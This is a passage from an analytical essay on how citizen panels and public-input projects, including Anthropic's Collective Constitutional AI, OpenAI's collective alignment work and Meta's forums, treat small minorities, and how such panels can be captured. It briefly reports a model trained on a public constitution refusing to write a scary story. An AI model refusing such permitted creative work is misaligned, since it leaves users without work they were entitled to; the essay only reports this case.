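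Testimony is one way to win those votes. A witness can address the whole panel at once, while a panel member speaks mainly to the others at the same table. Organisers can also call witnesses from groups that a lottery would almost never reach, such as people with dwarfism. Witnesses can prepare with other members of their group and speak on its behalf, whereas panel members attend as individuals.

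This suggests that, beyond the first few seats, a small minority may gain more from good testimony than from additional members. But the presence of minority members can still matter. The South Australian jury had both Aboriginal members and Aboriginal witnesses, so nobody can separate their effects. The Aboriginal jurors could answer other jurors' doubts at their tables after the witnesses had left. In Samuel Sommers's mock trials, white jurors considered the facts more carefully when Black jurors were present.

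Testimony also depends on who chooses the witnesses. In France, an organiser could have called a disabled person who supported assisted dying, or one who opposed it, and claimed in either case to have heard from the affected minority. When a minority is divided, a panel needs witnesses from more than one side. The safest way to find them is probably to let several of the minority's own organisations nominate speakers.

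### Other explanations

The Irish Convention's marriage vote might have gone the same way without any testimony, because public opinion was already moving in that direction. A 2013 legal comment on I-CONnect, the blog of a constitutional law journal, called the vote "not unexpected" and recognition "seemingly inevitable". On this view, the Convention mainly gave the government a reason to hold the referendum. Support was 79 per cent in the Convention and 62 per cent in the referendum two years later, which may mean that the weekend persuaded some members. However, the two figures are hard to compare, because a third of the Convention's members were politicians and the public had heard a long campaign from both sides.

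The choice of topic also affects the outcome, because a proposal that politicians allow onto the agenda is more likely to succeed whatever the witnesses say. The Irish parliament put same-sex marriage on the Convention's list, and a government firmly opposed to it would probably have kept it off. The South Australian case is evidence that politics isn't the whole explanation, because the jury rejected a plan that the government was still seriously considering and gave Aboriginal opposition as one of its reasons.

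Support from politicians seems to explain what happened after the panels' votes better than testimony does. In 2013 the Irish justice minister, Alan Shatter, welcomed the referendum on marriage, and his department began to draft the amendment. In 2024 the recommendations of an assembly and a parliamentary committee supported disabled campaigners and carers, but the government preferred a weaker text. The plan for the dump had little support in parliament, which helped its Aboriginal opponents.

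The most plausible reading of these four cases is that testimony can influence what a panel recommends, while governments and parliaments largely decide whether the minority benefits. Four cases without comparison groups can't establish even that testimony influences recommendations. An organiser could test this by running two panels on the same question and having the affected group testify to only one of them before the vote. The other panel could then hear the same testimony and vote again, so that both panels would hear it before making their final recommendations.

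## Capture: control of the question, the evidence and the follow-up

Capture means that an interested party controls a panel's question, evidence, members or results. It doesn't require bribery, or even bad intentions. A captured panel can be worse for a minority than no panel, because the interested party can then say that ordinary people chose the result.

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is one of the best-documented tests. President Emmanuel Macron set it up after the 2018 Gilets jaunes (yellow vest) protests, which began partly over a planned carbon tax rise. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 randomly selected people worked out how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels "in a spirit of social justice". Recruiters balanced the members by age, gender, education, region, type of settlement and job. France doesn't recognise race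 or religion in its statistics, as Grist notes, so the recruiters had no official figures for balancing the members by either.

About 30 researchers observed the convention. In *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) conclude that organisers and experts had a great deal of influence but the members kept their freedom of choice. Their account is often critical, but one co-author, Jean-Michel Fourniau, had sat on the committee that ran the convention. Another, Hélène Landemore, is "a passionate advocate" of giving such assemblies real power, according to Washington Monthly (2023).

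### The question

A company that asks its panel "How can the model remove more abuse?" has already left out the people whose harmless posts the model removes. Narrow questions mostly hurt small groups whose problems the panel's commissioner has never noticed or would find expensive to solve.

In France, a governance committee set the agenda. The prime minister chose its two co-chairs, who appointed 13 others, and two more seats rotated among the citizens. The committee divided the members into groups on housing, work, transport, food and consumption. All five topics concern the demand for energy, so the convention hardly discussed nuclear power. Dividing emissions by everyday activity is a reasonable choice, and Giraudet and colleagues don't suggest that anyone made it to protect the nuclear industry, though a choice made for that reason would have had the same effect on the debate.

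The members did change the agenda. In the first session, 72 of the 136 who answered a survey supported raising the carbon tax to limit emissions. During a discussion with economists in the second session, a few members interrupted angrily to say they weren't there to make up for the government's failures on the tax. The convention then dropped the subject, and in the final session 57 per cent of those voting backed a five-year moratorium on discussing any increase.

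Giraudet and colleagues treat this as a sign of independence, and the members did defy the experts. But it also shows that a few angry people can remove an option that about half the panel supports. Some supporters may have changed their minds, and others may have decided the argument wasn't worth having.

Outsiders could detect a slanted question more easily if the commissioner published earlier drafts and any requests from members to widen it. They could also compare the question with the complaints the company had already received. If Black users had complained for years about lost posts and the question covered only missed abuse, the company would need to explain why it had left out the lost posts.

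### Experts and briefing papers

Accurate evidence can still mislead a panel. Suppose people on a platform write 100,000 harmless posts, 500 of which contain a reclaimed slur. The platform's moderation model wrongly removes 400 of those 500 and 600 of the other 99,500. The company can truthfully tell the panel that the model wrongly removes only 1 per cent of harmless posts, even though it removes 80 per cent of the harmless posts that contain a reclaimed slur.

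An affected minority with no researchers of its own is most likely to lose from such a briefing. A panel member might ask for separate figures on that minority, but only the company has them. The political theorist Samuel Bagg describes a similar problem in government, where officials who depend on an industry for information often favour it by default.

French members relied heavily on the experts. Of 65 who answered a survey in the final session, 92 per cent named the outside speakers among their most important sources, and 74 per cent named the convention's technical advisers. The governance committee invited most speakers at its own discretion and didn't always explain its choices. It met only some of the members' requests for particular experts. Speakers on the same topic usually spoke in turn, with no chance to challenge one another's evidence. The organisers didn't always separate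 academic experts from campaigners.

Members' gratitude to the experts, which Giraudet and colleagues also report, can't show whether the evidence was fair, because people who never hear an objection don't know it is missing. A better check is a public list of everyone the organisers considered inviting, including who proposed them, who paid them and why the organisers rejected some. For instance, the speaker list from France's later end-of-life convention made it easy to see that disability-rights organisations were absent.

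### Lobbying or paying members

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero thinks legislators chosen by lottery are harder to capture than politicians. *Lottocracy* (Greene, 2026), a review of his book, describes his proposal to replace elected parliaments with 20 legislatures chosen by lottery, each dealing with one subject. The Dish's *Legislation By Lotto* (2014) describes an earlier version in which each legislature had 300 members serving three-year terms.

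Guerrero argues that policy is now too complex for voters to hold politicians to account, so powerful interests can easily capture elected officials, according to Equality by Lot's *Alexander Guerrero* (2014). In *A Lottocratic Political System Would Empower Ordinary People* (2025), he complains that the interests of wealthy donors dominate both main American parties. A lottery removes campaigns, so nobody needs a donor to win a seat.

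An interest group could still offer members well-paid jobs after they serve. Guerrero proposes safeguards against this, but Boston Review's *Lottocracy* points out that the same safeguards might work for elected politicians. If they do, his case rests on the kinds of capture that elections create.

Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, argue that a lottery could make capture worse. A lottery-chosen member has one chance to profit and, unlike an elected politician, doesn't risk losing the next election by selling out. A trade group known for rewarding members after their terms end could influence new ones without making an explicit offer. Landa and Pevnick also expect wealthy groups to try to shape public opinion before the draw, since a random sample would reflect the public's views.

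The threat of losing an election protects a small minority less than this argument implies. Landa and Pevnick describe it as pressure to choose policies that most constituents can accept. A politician who helps a company by harming most voters may lose the next election, but one who harms only 1 per cent of them probably won't. A panel overseeing AI models often wouldn't replace elected officials anyway, because the alternative is usually the company's own staff, who depend on it for their salaries.

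Guerrero's argument also has a weak point, because a lottery hides the members' identities only until the draw. After that, a company with the list of members knows whom to approach. A secret ballot makes votes harder to buy because the company can't check how members voted, but it could still reward them for what they said aloud. The company could also encourage sympathisers to misreport their characteristics to get a seat.

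A company might not need to win over many panel members to block a proposal. Suppose 85 of 100 members support an exception for reclaimed slurs that the company would find expensive. If the panel decides by bare majority, the company would have to win over 35 of them to block it. With an 80 per cent threshold, it would need only six. A high threshold therefore makes it easier to stop a panel from helping a minority.

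Landa and Pevnick acknowledge that wealthy groups have not mounted such campaigns around deliberative polls or British Columbia's assembly. They attribute this to low stakes, since the polls were not binding and it was not obvious in advance who would win or lose from electoral reform. The lack of known bribery is therefore weak evidence about panels with real power over a profitable product.

They also describe a trade-off over how long members serve. Long terms give lobbyists time to build relationships, while short terms leave members dependent on the permanent staff who explain the subject. Members of a panel that meets for only four weekends have few votes to sell and get much of their knowledge of the subject from the organisers, so biased evidence is probably a greater danger than bribery.

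Organisers could require members to record gifts and outside contacts, and could bar them from working for the company for a few years. Severe punishments would be riskier. Landa and Pevnick expect them to deter some of the people invited, leaving members who are more confident and more willing to take risks. A migrant who fears any trouble with the law might be among the first to refuse.

According to Landa and Pevnick, Cristina Lafont objects that under government by lottery, everyone outside the panel is expected to defer to decisions without knowing whether they could reasonably accept the reasons for them. Lafont and Nadia Urbinati have since argued against such systems in their book *The Lottocratic Mentality*. The objection is weaker for an advisory panel, because the public can still argue against its recommendations. It becomes strong again if the company treats the panel's approval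 as final, because a Black user whose posts had been removed would then be told, in effect, that the public had already decided.

### The drafts and the vote

Between sessions, facilitators compiled the French members' ideas, technical advisers assessed them and lawyers put them into legal language. Giraudet and colleagues saw some experts push certain measures or dismiss others, and facilitators didn't always intervene. In the researchers' view, some measures on buildings and European farm policy strongly reflected expert opinion. Others, such as those on speed limits and the food industry, differed from what most experts had suggested.

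Members could reject legal wording that misrepresented their intentions, but only if at least 15 of them voted against it. They rejected 5 of 95 texts. A rule like this works for mistakes that many members notice, but it would do little for two wheelchair users who saw that a text on home renovation had left out wheelchair access.

The final report also recommended turning the CESE, which hosted this convention too, into a chamber for public participation. The proposal had no direct connection with cutting emissions, and Macron had previously talked of replacing the CESE. The recommendation doesn't prove that anyone at the CESE planted the idea, but outsiders should look for recommendations that benefit the organiser and fall outside the panel's task.

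For the final vote, the organisers grouped 150 measures into 44 blocks of one to 13. Members learned the voting rules only hours beforehand, and many wanted to vote on each measure separately. They passed 43 of the 44 blocks, nearly all with at least 85 per cent support. Giraudet and colleagues think voting by block raised support. Trust among members probably did too, because each had helped to draft only about a fifth of the measures. *Deliberating on Climate Action*, an earlier account of the convention, mentions a strong emphasis on consensus that left little room for dissent.

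Voting on measures as a block is bad for a group that only one of them would harm. Suppose a block contains nine popular measures and one that would make travel harder for disabled drivers. Anyone who wants to stop that one must also vote against the other nine. Organisers could let any five members demand a separate vote on any measure, which would take a few minutes each time.

### What the commissioner keeps

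Macron had promised to pass the convention's measures "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the government. In *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, Courant (2021) presents this as a promise the state could not keep. Macron accepted 146 of the 149 measures but rejected a change to the constitution's preamble, a 4 per cent tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit. The government then reworked the proposals into a bill. According to Verfassungsblog, critics said the resulting law dropped or weakened many of them.

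In February 2021 the members gave the government's follow-up an average of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of the 96 valid votes were zeros. These were apparently protest votes, since a similar number of members gave zero on many individual measures, whatever had happened to those measures. Without the zeros, the average would still have been only about 4.2.

Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) found in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* that the convention had more impact than critics generally assume. The government had carried out 20 per cent of the recommendations and another 51 per cent in modified form. It preferred incentives to regulation and responded more to detailed recommendations. The preference for detail could hurt a small group, whose ideas may stay vague unless the lawyers and technical advisers spend time on them.

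A commissioner's refusal can also protect people. About 40 per cent of members had voted against the lower speed limit, and Macron said he had made a similar mistake before. The 2018 protests were partly about a lower limit that mainly affected rural roads. Panels can misjudge how a burden will fall on non-members, so requiring the commissioner to accept every proposal would close one route to capture but also remove a safeguard.

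The best systematic evidence on selective adoption comes from Spain. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) followed proposals from 39 local participation schemes in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid between 2007 and 2011. The schemes included participatory budgets, strategic plans, advisory councils and one-off consultations. The researchers sampled up to 20 proposals from each scheme, 611 in total, and used documents and 162 interviews to find out what happened to each.

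Font and colleagues (2018) had reliable information on 555 proposals. Local authorities had fully carried out 36 per cent of these, rejected about 32 per cent, and changed or partly carried out a similar share. The next table shows the chances the researchers estimated for different kinds of proposal, after allowing for other differences between them.

| Proposal | Rejected | Changed or partly carried out | Fully carried out |
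|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians and officials both supported it | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| One or both did not | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Low cost | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| High cost | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Fitted existing policy | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| Challenged existing policy | 40% | 34% | 26% |

The pattern suggests that authorities mostly chose proposals they already liked. The researchers may have overestimated the effect of internal support, though, because they relied partly on interviews held years later, when officials knew which proposals had succeeded and might remember having supported them. They may also have overestimated how much authorities did overall, because the worst-run schemes left no records to sample.

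Font and colleagues didn't record which proposals would have helped minorities. But a minority that needs a panel's help usually wants to change an existing policy, and the change may cost a lot for each person who benefits. The table suggests that such proposals are less likely to be adopted. A company could adopt eight of a panel's ten recommendations and announce an 80 per cent success rate, even if the two it rejected were the only ones that would have helped Black or disabled users.

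The company might have good reasons for refusing those two, so selective adoption doesn't prove capture. It should answer every recommendation separately, explain each change, and say who would have benefited. Some panel members could also monitor what happens next. In Spain, proposals from participatory budgets had a 51 per cent chance of full adoption, compared with 30 per cent for those from other schemes. Font and colleagues suggest that citizen oversight may be one reason. Another is that the authorities had already set the money aside.

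### More power, or a narrower task

Landemore thinks assemblies need more power. In an interview published as DemNext's *Politics Without Politicians*, she argues that purely advisory ones are prone to capture and to "participation washing", which gives people only the illusion of control. Landa and Pevnick would instead have randomly selected bodies inform elected politicians, but give the bodies' decisions no authority, because power attracts people who want to buy it.

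Both could be right, because panel members are worth paying off if their decisions are binding, and the commissioner can ignore them if they aren't. The evidence for the second problem is much stronger. The Spanish and French studies measured selective adoption, but the buying of panel members on a large scale is still only predicted.

Bagg (2022), in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, accepts that ordinary people can help to resist powerful interests but would give them a narrower task than making policy. Policymaking is open-ended, so panel members need a lot of teaching, which gives their teachers influence over them. Bagg would instead have "citizen oversight juries" judge particular disputes against well-defined standards. Jurors would need little training and would have no political career to protect.

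In the slur case, a jury could examine a random sample of removed posts and decide whether the model had followed the company's rule on reclaimed language. The company would find this hard to manipulate if it chose neither the posts nor the jurors. But if the rule required the model to flag every slur, the jury would have to find that the model had followed it even when it removed harmless posts. Oversight helps a minority only if the rule protects that minority, and an interested party could try to control how the rule is written.

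Bagg also argues that a small jury can check powerful people without mirroring the population. This is plausible for corruption, where independence matters most, but less reassuring for judgements about a minority's language, because a jury of 12 will usually include nobody from a very small group.

### Lobbying by small groups

An organisation captures a panel if it decides what the members may discuss, withholds figures they need or rewards those who agree with it. Arguing openly for its own interests isn't capture, provided its opponents can reply and the members can reject its case without losing anything. The same test applies to an AI company and a disability organisation, though a minority's organisation would rarely have the money or the access to capture a panel.

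A ban on lobbying can therefore hurt the weaker side more. The company would still supply the data and perhaps write the question, while the disability organisation would lose its main way of reaching the members. The Irish assembly excluded people who had campaigned on its topics, which had a similar drawback.

The French convention let members meet businesses, unions and politicians between sessions, though its organisers made group discussions and drafting confidential from the sixth session to limit outside pressure. Members of the public sent about 3,400 contributions through the convention's website. The convention made little use of them, though submissions from known organisations occasionally came up in discussion. If this is typical, an individual with a rare problem has a better chance of being heard through an organisation.

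Open lobbying would still favour whoever could afford the most meetings. Organisers could limit this by hearing outside groups only in recorded sessions, giving opposing sides equal time and paying the costs of groups with little money. They should also ask every group to name its funders, since a company could pay a friendly charity to speak for the people its model harms.

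## Public panels on AI behaviour held so far

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviews projects based on deliberative democracy that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each commissioned. These projects and their successors are the closest thing so far to citizen panels on AI behaviour, but several didn't choose their members by lottery.

A random sample gives everyone in a population a known chance of being invited. A quota sample only needs the right numbers of people from groups such as women and young people, and recruiters often fill it from lists of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Some projects recruit volunteers who meet a few conditions. Both quota samples and volunteer groups can match the population in traits such as age and sex, but people who never join survey lists or see the advertisement have no chance of taking part.

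### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" on short statements and can add their own. They didn't discuss the statements with one another. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team turned the answers into a behaviour document and trained a model on it.

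A survey company supplied 1,002 adults who matched the American population by age, gender, income and region, in effect a quota sample. The researchers couldn't balance it by race because the company's tools didn't track race. They also admitted only people who had talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilot tests without this screen, participants had sent in off-topic or meaningless statements.

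Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently read about it and discussed it. The screen would have removed more people from groups with less contact with the technology, and without data on race nobody can check whether those groups included ethnic minorities. The team had also considered starting recruitment from networks such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, according to Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*. That would have brought in more members of some minorities, but mainly those who work in the field.

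Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and requests that this kind of training could not meet, which left 275. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, which is roughly one in seven of the remaining statements. A group that made up 3 per cent of the sample would have had 30 members, but only about four of them would have voted on any one statement.

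### Group-aware consensus

The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score meant to protect against the tyranny of the majority. Polis first places participants on a two-dimensional map, so that people who vote alike are close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into opinion groups, and in this case it found two. The score of a statement s is the agreement rate in each group, multiplied together:

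GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

The agreement score runs from 0, when nobody in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everybody in every group does. The median statement scored 0.70. The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They chose that number to keep the two documents comparable and avoid surprises in training, not because they had judged how much dissent was acceptable for a rule.

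With two groups, a statement fails if fewer than 72.3 per cent of either group agree, however popular it is in the other. An opinion minority can therefore block a rule if the algorithm recognises it as a group. Suppose instead that group A has 60 per cent of the participants, group B has 40 per cent, and a minority of 3 per cent, all in B, unanimously rejects a rule. If 90 per cent of A and 85 per cent of B agree with the rule, it still clears the threshold in both groups.

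| How the algorithm divides people | Agreement in each group | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90%, 85% | 0.765 | Passes |
| A, the rest of B, and the minority | 90%, 92%, 0% | 0 | Fails |

Each person's vote is the same in both rows. The minority is half of the 15 per cent of group B that doesn't agree, and it can stop the rule only if it is counted as a separate group.

The algorithm groups people by their votes on all the statements, so a minority that objects to a single rule but agrees with its neighbours about honesty, privacy and politeness will probably be placed in a larger group rather than get its own. Affected minorities are often in this position. Group-aware consensus should work better for people who disagree with the majority about many things, such as members of a smaller political camp.

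The number of groups also affects whether a statement passes. A statement with 88 per cent agreement in every group scores 0.774 and passes if there are two groups, but scores 0.681 and fails if there are three.

The same filter can remove rules that would protect a minority. Suppose 95 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B want the model to take special care with a minority's language. That is 81 per cent of all participants, but the score is only 0.57. "Unsure" votes also lower a statement's score, because the formula uses only the share who agree. If 65 per cent of each group favoured an exception for reclaimed slurs, 30 per cent were unsure and 5 per cent were opposed, the exception would score 0.42. It would fail because many people had never thought about the problem, and participants in this exercise had no witnesses to explain it to them.

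### Which rules about minorities survived

The researchers started the site off with 21 example statements of their own, including "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". That statement isn't among the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, and Huang and colleagues don't explain why. Their appendix gives examples of statements that failed, including a pair on whether the common good or individual liberty should come first, but not this one. It probably fell below the cut-off, since the researchers had marked it in advance as potentially controversial. The project published its voting data, so an outsider could check.

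Two related examples, one about rectifying historical injustices and one about respecting non-Western perspectives, are also missing from the final document. Anthropic's constitution at the time had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries, while the public version had none. Every participant lived in the United States, so the people those principles protected had no vote.

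None of the 21 examples from Anthropic's staff mentioned disability, but participants proposed at least three statements about it. The researchers merged these into a principle favouring the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Anthropic later added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution it used for its Claude 3 models, released in 2024, and credited this project. This is a rare case of public input leading a company to add protection for a minority to a model it sold. The published results don't show whether disabled people wrote the original statements.

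Moderation also affected minorities. One statement that the moderators removed would have kept people with a criminal record from using AI. Anthropic presents the removal as a judgement call on which reasonable people could disagree. It probably protected a vulnerable group, but moderators with different views could use the same discretion to remove a statement that a small group badly needed.

The surviving principles are mostly about equal treatment, acceptance of different kinds of people, and accessibility. Nearly everyone can easily support these, but they don't determine what a model should do in hard cases. For example, equal treatment could mean flagging every use of a slur, whoever writes it, or allowing each community to use the slurs aimed at it. Huang and colleagues let the model resolve any conflicts between principles.

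### The model trained on public rules

The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They tested both on BBQ, a set of questions that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it has too little information to answer. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine dimensions: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. The difference was largest for disability and physical appearance. The two models did equally well at mathematics and general knowledge.

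This result is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse for minorities, although Anthropic describes the difference as small. It is weaker evidence that the way participants were selected made a difference. The researchers compared one public document with one company document, so the gain could have come from the disability principle alone, which staff could have written themselves. BBQ also tests only for stereotypes, so a model could avoid every stereotype in the test and still remove reclaimed slurs.

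A popular rule can burden the people it doesn't suit, as one harmless example shows. The public constitution included a rule to chothe "least scary" response. When asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on this constitution refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. Most participants were presumably not thinking of horror fans when they voted, and the site gave them no examples of how a model would apply each rule.

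### OpenAI's collective alignment project

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, to judge chatbot replies instead of proposing rules. Each participant read between 5 and 20 invented requests, ranked four possible replies to each, explained the ranking, and rated and wrote criteria for a good reply. The participants were volunteers who could read English, though they could give their reasons in their own language.

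The company then had one of its reasoning models rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. An average can hide a small group's disagreement. If 3 per cent of participants had never agreed with the ranking and the rest had agreed 82.5 per cent of the time, the overall figure would still have been about 80 per cent.

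When OpenAI looked for changes to make to the Spec, it concentrated on preferences that participants shared. In one method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed edits and kept those that brought the Spec's ranking closer to the participants'. An edit that mattered only to a 3 per cent minority could raise average agreement by three points at most, so this method would tend to miss it. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals. The automated method missed that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent in one conversation, but the researcher noticed it. This suggests that a human reader may also be better at spotting concerns that few people raise, but OpenAI expects this method to become impractical with more participants.

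OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. Its internal reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, changes already under way and risks that participants had not considered, such as large-scale political manipulation. The company also says that public input is less likely to change rules that have more authority within the Spec. Those are defensible reasons to refuse a proposal, but participants had no part in applying them, and OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

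The company acknowledged that some disagreements reflect cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone", and left these for later research. It raised the possibility of several defaults, each reflecting different values. A minority might do better with its own default than with a compromise, provided its members could find it. But having their own default wouldn't help people when someone else's model screens their posts.

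### CoVal and its short version

In January 2026 OpenAI published more of what participants had written. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released the criteria for 986 of the invented requests, about 15,000 criteria in all. Participants had rated criteria from −10 (the reply should avoid this) to 10 (the reply should do this). The dataset has two versions:

- CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, even when they conflict. There are about 15 for each request.
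- CoVal-core keeps up to four for each request, choosing those with the highest average ratings that don't repeat or contradict one another.

Hitzig and colleagues warn that CoVal-core "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants. One of their examples is a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one participant wanted the reply to include Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice, and another criterion was that the reply should leave out religious commentary unless the user had asked for it. CoVal-core has no criterion about Islam, but it includes one for using simple analogies.

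The short version can also favour one minority over another. In a second example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". CoVal-core includes a criterion that the reply should affirm same-sex relationships as equally legitimate. Many gay people would welcome that, but a parent from a conservative religious minority might find that the reply contradicts the beliefs they wanted help explaining. Both groups could reasonably say they need protection, and an average rating can't show which group should get it.

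CoVal-full gives more weight to concerns that only one person raised. To score a reply, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated at 8 on average gets a weight of 8 × 2 = 16. One that a single person wrote and rated at 8 gets a weight of 8, which is half as much, although only a sixteenth as many people rated it. But participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so a member of a minority could record a concern without anyone else considering it. Under the four tests, that person had presence but very little voice.

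About 17 people rated the criteria for each request. If 3 per cent of the participants belonged to some minority and the organisers assigned requests at random, about 60 per cent of the requests would have had no rater from that minority.

The researchers checked the scores against the preferences of 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the project. For both versions, people preferred the higher-scoring of two replies a little over 60 per cent of the time. Hitzig and colleagues conclude that the short version keeps most of the useful information, which is true for predicting the preferences of the whole crowd. It also means that a developer could drop most of the criteria, including those that only a few people cared about, and see almost no change in this measure.

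### Meta's forums and the industry forum

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, has run a series of online deliberative polls with technology companies. Meta's first, in 2022, was about bullying and harassment in virtual reality. The second, in 2023, covered whether chatbots should discuss offensive topics, act like humans or take part in romantic relationships. A third, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. In June, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reported on another poll, in which 319 Americans discussed AI wearables, with a control group.

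A minority may have unusual interests in some products, such as wearables. Glasses that describe a scene can be very useful to a blind person, while most of the public may care more about strangers filming them. If 2 per cent of participants had serious trouble seeing, the forum would have had about six such people, too few for one in every small group.

The largest collaboration so far took place in November 2025, when 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the other companies involved. Participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to risky uses if the user had to approve the final step. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

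The finding most relevant to minorities is that participants in both countries preferred agents that adapt to the user's culture, but wanted them to ask the user instead of guessing from location or language. An agent that guesses from location would treat a Muslim in a mostly Hindu district of India as a Hindu. Asking avoids that mistake for the user, but not for people the agent contacts or assesses on the user's behalf.

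*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the two samples as nationally representative, which could mean that the recruiters drew them at random or filled quotas. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said another forum in 2026 would include more companies and cover more topics. In August 2026, the lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* still listed only the 2025 round.

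### A poll on a law about algorithms

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll about AI regulation, using a Colorado law as its starting point. The law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not chatbots. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed consumer rights, the legal duties of companies that build and use AI systems, and the use of AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing.

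These topics matter a great deal to minorities, since a biased algorithm can lead to someone losing a job or a home. But the poll was about what the law should require, so legislators would have to act, and a company couldn't settle the matter by revising its own behaviour document.

### Company sponsorship

A company that pays for a forum has a legitimate interest in learning what its customers want, but that can be a separate question from how to protect a minority. Before the industry forum, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* said that the forum would improve "product market fit" and help build trust and legitimacy with users. Meta reports that one of the forum's two guiding questions was where users see the most value in AI agents. That question gives participants little reason to think of people who aren't users, such as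 someone whom an employer's agent wrongly rejects.

The forum had some protection against slanted evidence, which is one way a panel can be captured. Academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, and some of them answered participants' questions. Two of the academics' institutions were Indian. The Collective Intelligence Project, which also advised the forum and had earlier worked with Anthropic on the public constitution, checked the materials too. None of this suggests bias, but an organisation representing disabled people or a religious minority would have been better placed to notice what the materials left out.

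Meta's summary of the industry forum presents the results as important for governance and as a model for further collaboration, but it lists no change that any of the six companies made in response. A minority group therefore could not use it to check whether the forum had improved the group's position. OpenAI, by contrast, reported that it had adopted some proposals and refused others.

### Publicly run assemblies

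French-speaking Switzerland held a publicly commissioned assembly in 2025, and Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, held one in 2026. In the company projects, participants gave individual answers that researchers then combined. Assembly members can instead hear an objection, answer it and change the wording before anything passes, though they can also outvote the person who raised it.

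A public body that commissions a panel usually has no product to sell. It can act on recommendations about the AI systems its own schools, offices or police use, but it can't rewrite OpenAI's Model Spec. A county assembly that wanted a chatbot to treat reclaimed language differently could ask the county to buy another product, or ask legislators for a new law.

Belgium held a publicly funded citizen panel on AI in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Critics argued that the panel built support for existing EU policy, which they thought already served the interests of large technology companies. Public funding doesn't guarantee a panel's independence, because a government can end up asking the panel to approve policy that companies have already shaped through lobbying.

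Panels commissioned by public bodies can also leave out small minorities. Snohomish County contains the reservation of the Tulalip Tribes, and a lottery could easily leave such a small community without a seat. However, a local assembly can more easily invite such a group to testify because its organisers know which communities live there, while a company with users in 100 countries has no comparable list of communities.

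The Collective Intelligence Project has tried another approach, aimed at opinion minorities, by running a deliberative process in the United States on what politically unbiased AI should mean. According to its *Democracy and AI*, no expert-written definition would be acceptable to all sides in such a polarised country. The process gives the smaller political camp a say in the standard. But both camps are large, and a standard they agree on could still ignore a group that belongs to neither.

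### Whether anyone published results by minority group

Readers need to see a minority's answers separately to find out how a rule would affect that minority. The next table shows how many people from a group making up 3 per cent of the population would be expected in each sample if the group took part at the average rate.

| Sample | Participants | Expected members of a 3 per cent group |
|---|---|---|
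| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 | 30 |
| Industry-Wide Forum, both countries | 503 | 15 |
| OpenAI, participants in the United States | about 330 | 10 |
| Meta's forum on wearables | 319 | 10 |
| National poll on AI policy | 202 | 6 |
| The same poll, Colorado | 52 | 1 or 2 |

All of these are far below the about 100 members needed to estimate a group's opinion to within ten percentage points. Organisers would have had to recruit extra members, as was done for the Australian poll on reconciliation.

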